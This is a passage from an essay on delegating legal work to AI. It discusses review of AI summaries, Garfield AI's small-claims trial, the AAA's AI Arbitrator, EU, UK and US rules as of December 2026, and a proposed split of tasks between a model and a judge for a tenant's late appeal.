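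The interface can be improved. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 206 law students summarized by Worledge and colleagues, found that AI highlighting of a complaint cut task time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to passages in the document itself, which a summary makes easier to skip.

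Omissions are harder to fix through human review. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the general point that a summary can reverse its source's meaning through omission alone. Suppose a model drafts an order dismissing the tenant's appeal and never mentions that the printed notice carried the wrong date. Every citation could be real and every sentence true, so a reviewer who checks only the draft would approve it. Reading the whole file to catch the omission would use up much of the time the model saved.

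### A paragraph, a lawsuit and an award

Courts and lawyers already give models very different amounts of authority. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge who is now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, gave ChatGPT very little. He said in 2023 that he had asked it to summarize an area of law and had put its answer in a judgment. He already knew what the paragraph should say, and he took full responsibility for it.

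This use avoids most of the problems above, because Birss could recognize a wrong answer on sight. Other judges may not always limit themselves to questions where they can do that. In a Northwestern University survey, more than 60% of responding federal judges had used AI in their work and 22% used it daily or weekly, according to the lawyer Don Ho (2026). Some use it to draft rulings or to look for weaknesses in the lawyers' arguments. A judge looking for weaknesses wants ones she hasn't yet thought of, so she has to check the answer against the file.

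Garfield AI, an English law firm, uses a language model to do most of the work on small claims. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms, approved the firm in 2025 and required, among other conditions, that the client approve each step. The regulator also said that the system would not propose case law, because it might invent cases, and that named solicitors would remain accountable.

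In the firm's first trial, the freelancer Tamires Camal Taquidir sought about £7,000 that a hospitality business owed her for HR work. According to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*, Garfield produced the letters before the claim, the documents for disclosure, four witness statements and the trial bundles. On 14 May 2026, after a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, the judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed a counterclaim.

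However, a person presented the case at trial. The Law Gazette reports that Garfield hired Dominic Li, a junior barrister, shortly beforehand. Li called the AI-drafted documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". The other side had a solicitor and a barrister, while Taquidir paid about £400 in fees, according to Legal Cheek.

One win is weak evidence of quality, since Taquidir may have had the stronger case, and judging quality would take the results of many claims. The price is better evidence that the service is useful, because few solicitors could prepare a three-hour trial for £400, and many people in Taquidir's position would otherwise write off the debt or do the paperwork alone.

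The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that runs arbitrations, delegates more. Its AI Arbitrator drafts the decision itself. The AAA opened it on 3 November 2025 to construction disputes with two parties and no hearing, as American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced. Both parties have to agree to use it. The association's page on the AI Arbitrator describes the process:

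1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The software summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The software analyzes the main issues, and a human arbitrator edits the analysis.
4. The software drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The second step is a good safeguard because each party knows its own case and has a strong reason to look for omissions. But the parties don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they couldn't tell if the arbitrator approved the draft unchanged.

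Few results are available so far for the AAA's AI arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because parties must consent to its use. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. The AAA was already advertising 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of 35% to 45%, but these figures could not have come from finished cases at that point. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports another AAA estimate, that resolution time would fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, or by 40% to 50%. The AAA now attributes its savings figures to "early results", but it gives no number of cases or comparison group, so nobody can check them.

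The AAA also published a survey with the research company Jus Mundi, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, as the title implies, or they may have started using it because they already trusted it.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies court software as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. The Act allows these systems but requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and its preamble says that a human must still make the final decision. Purely administrative tools are not high-risk, and a tool that only counts days probably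 isn't either, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks.

The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for the list that includes courts as 2 December 2027 on its page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. From then, as *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) notes, the people overseeing a high-risk system will have to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since most lawyers who filed invented cases in 2026 had presumably heard of earlier incidents.

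In England and Wales, the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It tells them always to read the underlying documents, which is the right precaution against omissions. Judges may use AI for administrative work and, with care, to summarize text. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research they can't verify independently. Judges generally don't have to disclose using it.

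The reason given in the guidance is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That was already doubtful when the judiciary published it, because sixteen American law professors had just preferred Gemini's answers to their colleagues'. Convincing reasoning is arguably the danger, as with GPT-4.1's failed judgment in the Polish exam, because a judge who expects clumsy reasoning from a chatbot may check it less carefully when it reads well.

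American federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. It lets judges use and test AI, tells them to verify the output, and cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It leaves detailed policies to individual courts, and Ho notes that federal courts have no uniform standards for disclosure or quality control. Whether litigants learn that a model drafted a ruling may therefore depend on the courtroom.

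Lawyers face stricter duties than judges in one respect, because others can punish them for breaches. Under the American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion, the existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision apply to generative AI, and how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Some courts now require checks explicitly. UNC Law Library describes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". English lawyers are likewise responsible for whatever they put before a court. These rules deal well with invented cases, but they cannot ensure that a lawyer notices an argument the model omitted.

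### Wider delegation in small, consensual disputes

Delegation looks most attractive in small disputes. If a dispute over £7,000 needs several days of professional time on each side, the costs can exceed what is at stake, and people with good claims give up. *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay on the AAA's site, calls the AAA's system a worthwhile and necessary experiment and points to how fast AI is improving. Two businesses that choose the system understand what they are agreeing to, and the decision sets no precedent for anyone else.

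Human decision-making is also often worse than people assume. The Los Angeles court gave each debt case about four minutes. A defendant there might well be better off if a model checked every requirement and a person reviewed only the cases it flagged.

But those defendants had not consented to anything, and most never responded. The AAA expects its tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. Consent would be just as weak in some of those cases, because standard contracts in those fields raise the same problem as an arbitration clause in a lease.

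Unequal parties create another difficulty. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026) reports that Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested models on difficult legal questions from real cases and found that the quality of the arguments could significantly influence the decision. This isn't a defect in itself, since good arguments should persuade a judge too. But a judge can ask an unrepresented tenant what the notice said, while a system that decides on documents alone has only what she thought to submit. Models may also reduce the inequality if the weaker party can use one to prepare her case, as Taquidir did.

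Courts may not correct a model's legal mistakes in arbitration, because they generally review awards on narrow grounds and leave ordinary mistakes of law alone. The Quebec award was set aside because its sources didn't exist. An award in which a model cited real cases but weighed them badly might have stood.

The case for wider delegation therefore seems good when both sides could have refused, the papers contain nearly everything relevant, and the loser can get a fresh human decision cheaply, but much weaker when any of these conditions is missing. A dispute between two contractors over an invoice could meet all three if the AAA added a cheap appeal to a human. The tenant's case meets none of them because she didn't choose the process, the key fact is something a clerk told her, and she has already lost one chance to be heard by missing a deadline.

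### Dividing up the late appeal

Suppose the tenant's court wants to use a current model on her late appeal. It could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count the days, and accept the appeal if it is on time | Model alone | A rule fixes the answer, and the landlord can object to a miscount |
| Tell her that the appeal looks late and that she may explain why | Model alone, using wording the court has approved | The message decides nothing and costs little to correct |
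| Point her to the fee waiver, the bond deadline and local legal aid | Model, with review by the court's self-help staff | Models explain law better than they find local services |
| Gather the notice, the filing record and her statement, with page references | Model, with review by someone who opens the file | Search is where assistance helped most, but a summary can leave out the decisive fact |
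| Find the law on late appeals | Model, with review by a law clerk | It may cite an invented or irrelevant case, or miss a conflicting one |
| Decide whether the court clerk really gave her the wrong date | Judge | This may depend on whom to believe, and the clerk works for the court |
| Decide whether the mistake is good cause | Judge | The law asks for a value trade-off, and no answer key exists to check a model against |
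| Write the order | Model drafts from the judge's stated reasons, and the judge revises | Drafting saves time, but the reasons have to be the ones that decided the case |

The first step deliberately lets the model accept an appeal by itself but not reject one. If the model wrongly treats a late appeal as timely, the landlord has a strong incentive to point this out. But if it wrongly treats a timely appeal as late, the only person likely to object is a tenant without a lawyer, who may assume the computer is right. Massachusetts already applies this principle to human clerks in small claims.

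The judge should hear the tenant and reach at least a provisional view before reading anything the model has written about good cause. Otherwise she is reviewing a finished opinion, which seems to be the mistake the arbitrator in Quebec made. Afterward, she could ask the model for the best argument against her decision, or for facts in the file that her reasons don't mention, and then check whatever it finds against the documents.

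People who object to AI judges on grounds of legitimacy would leave the two decisions to the judge however good the models became. People who care only about quality would do the same for now, because models have switched between strict law and open-ended fairness depending on the instruction. The second group should be willing to change the table if a model were shown to respond to the clerk's mistake but not to the tenant's likability.

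The arrangement would take a few minutes of a clerk's time and perhaps a quarter of an hour of the judge's. That is more time than a debt case gets in Los Angeles, so a court with 30,000 files might be tempted to drop the reviews first, since no individual order would show that they were missing. The court could test whether the reviews are worth keeping by planting known errors, such as a missing notice or an invented case, in a small share of training files and counting how many the reviewers catch.
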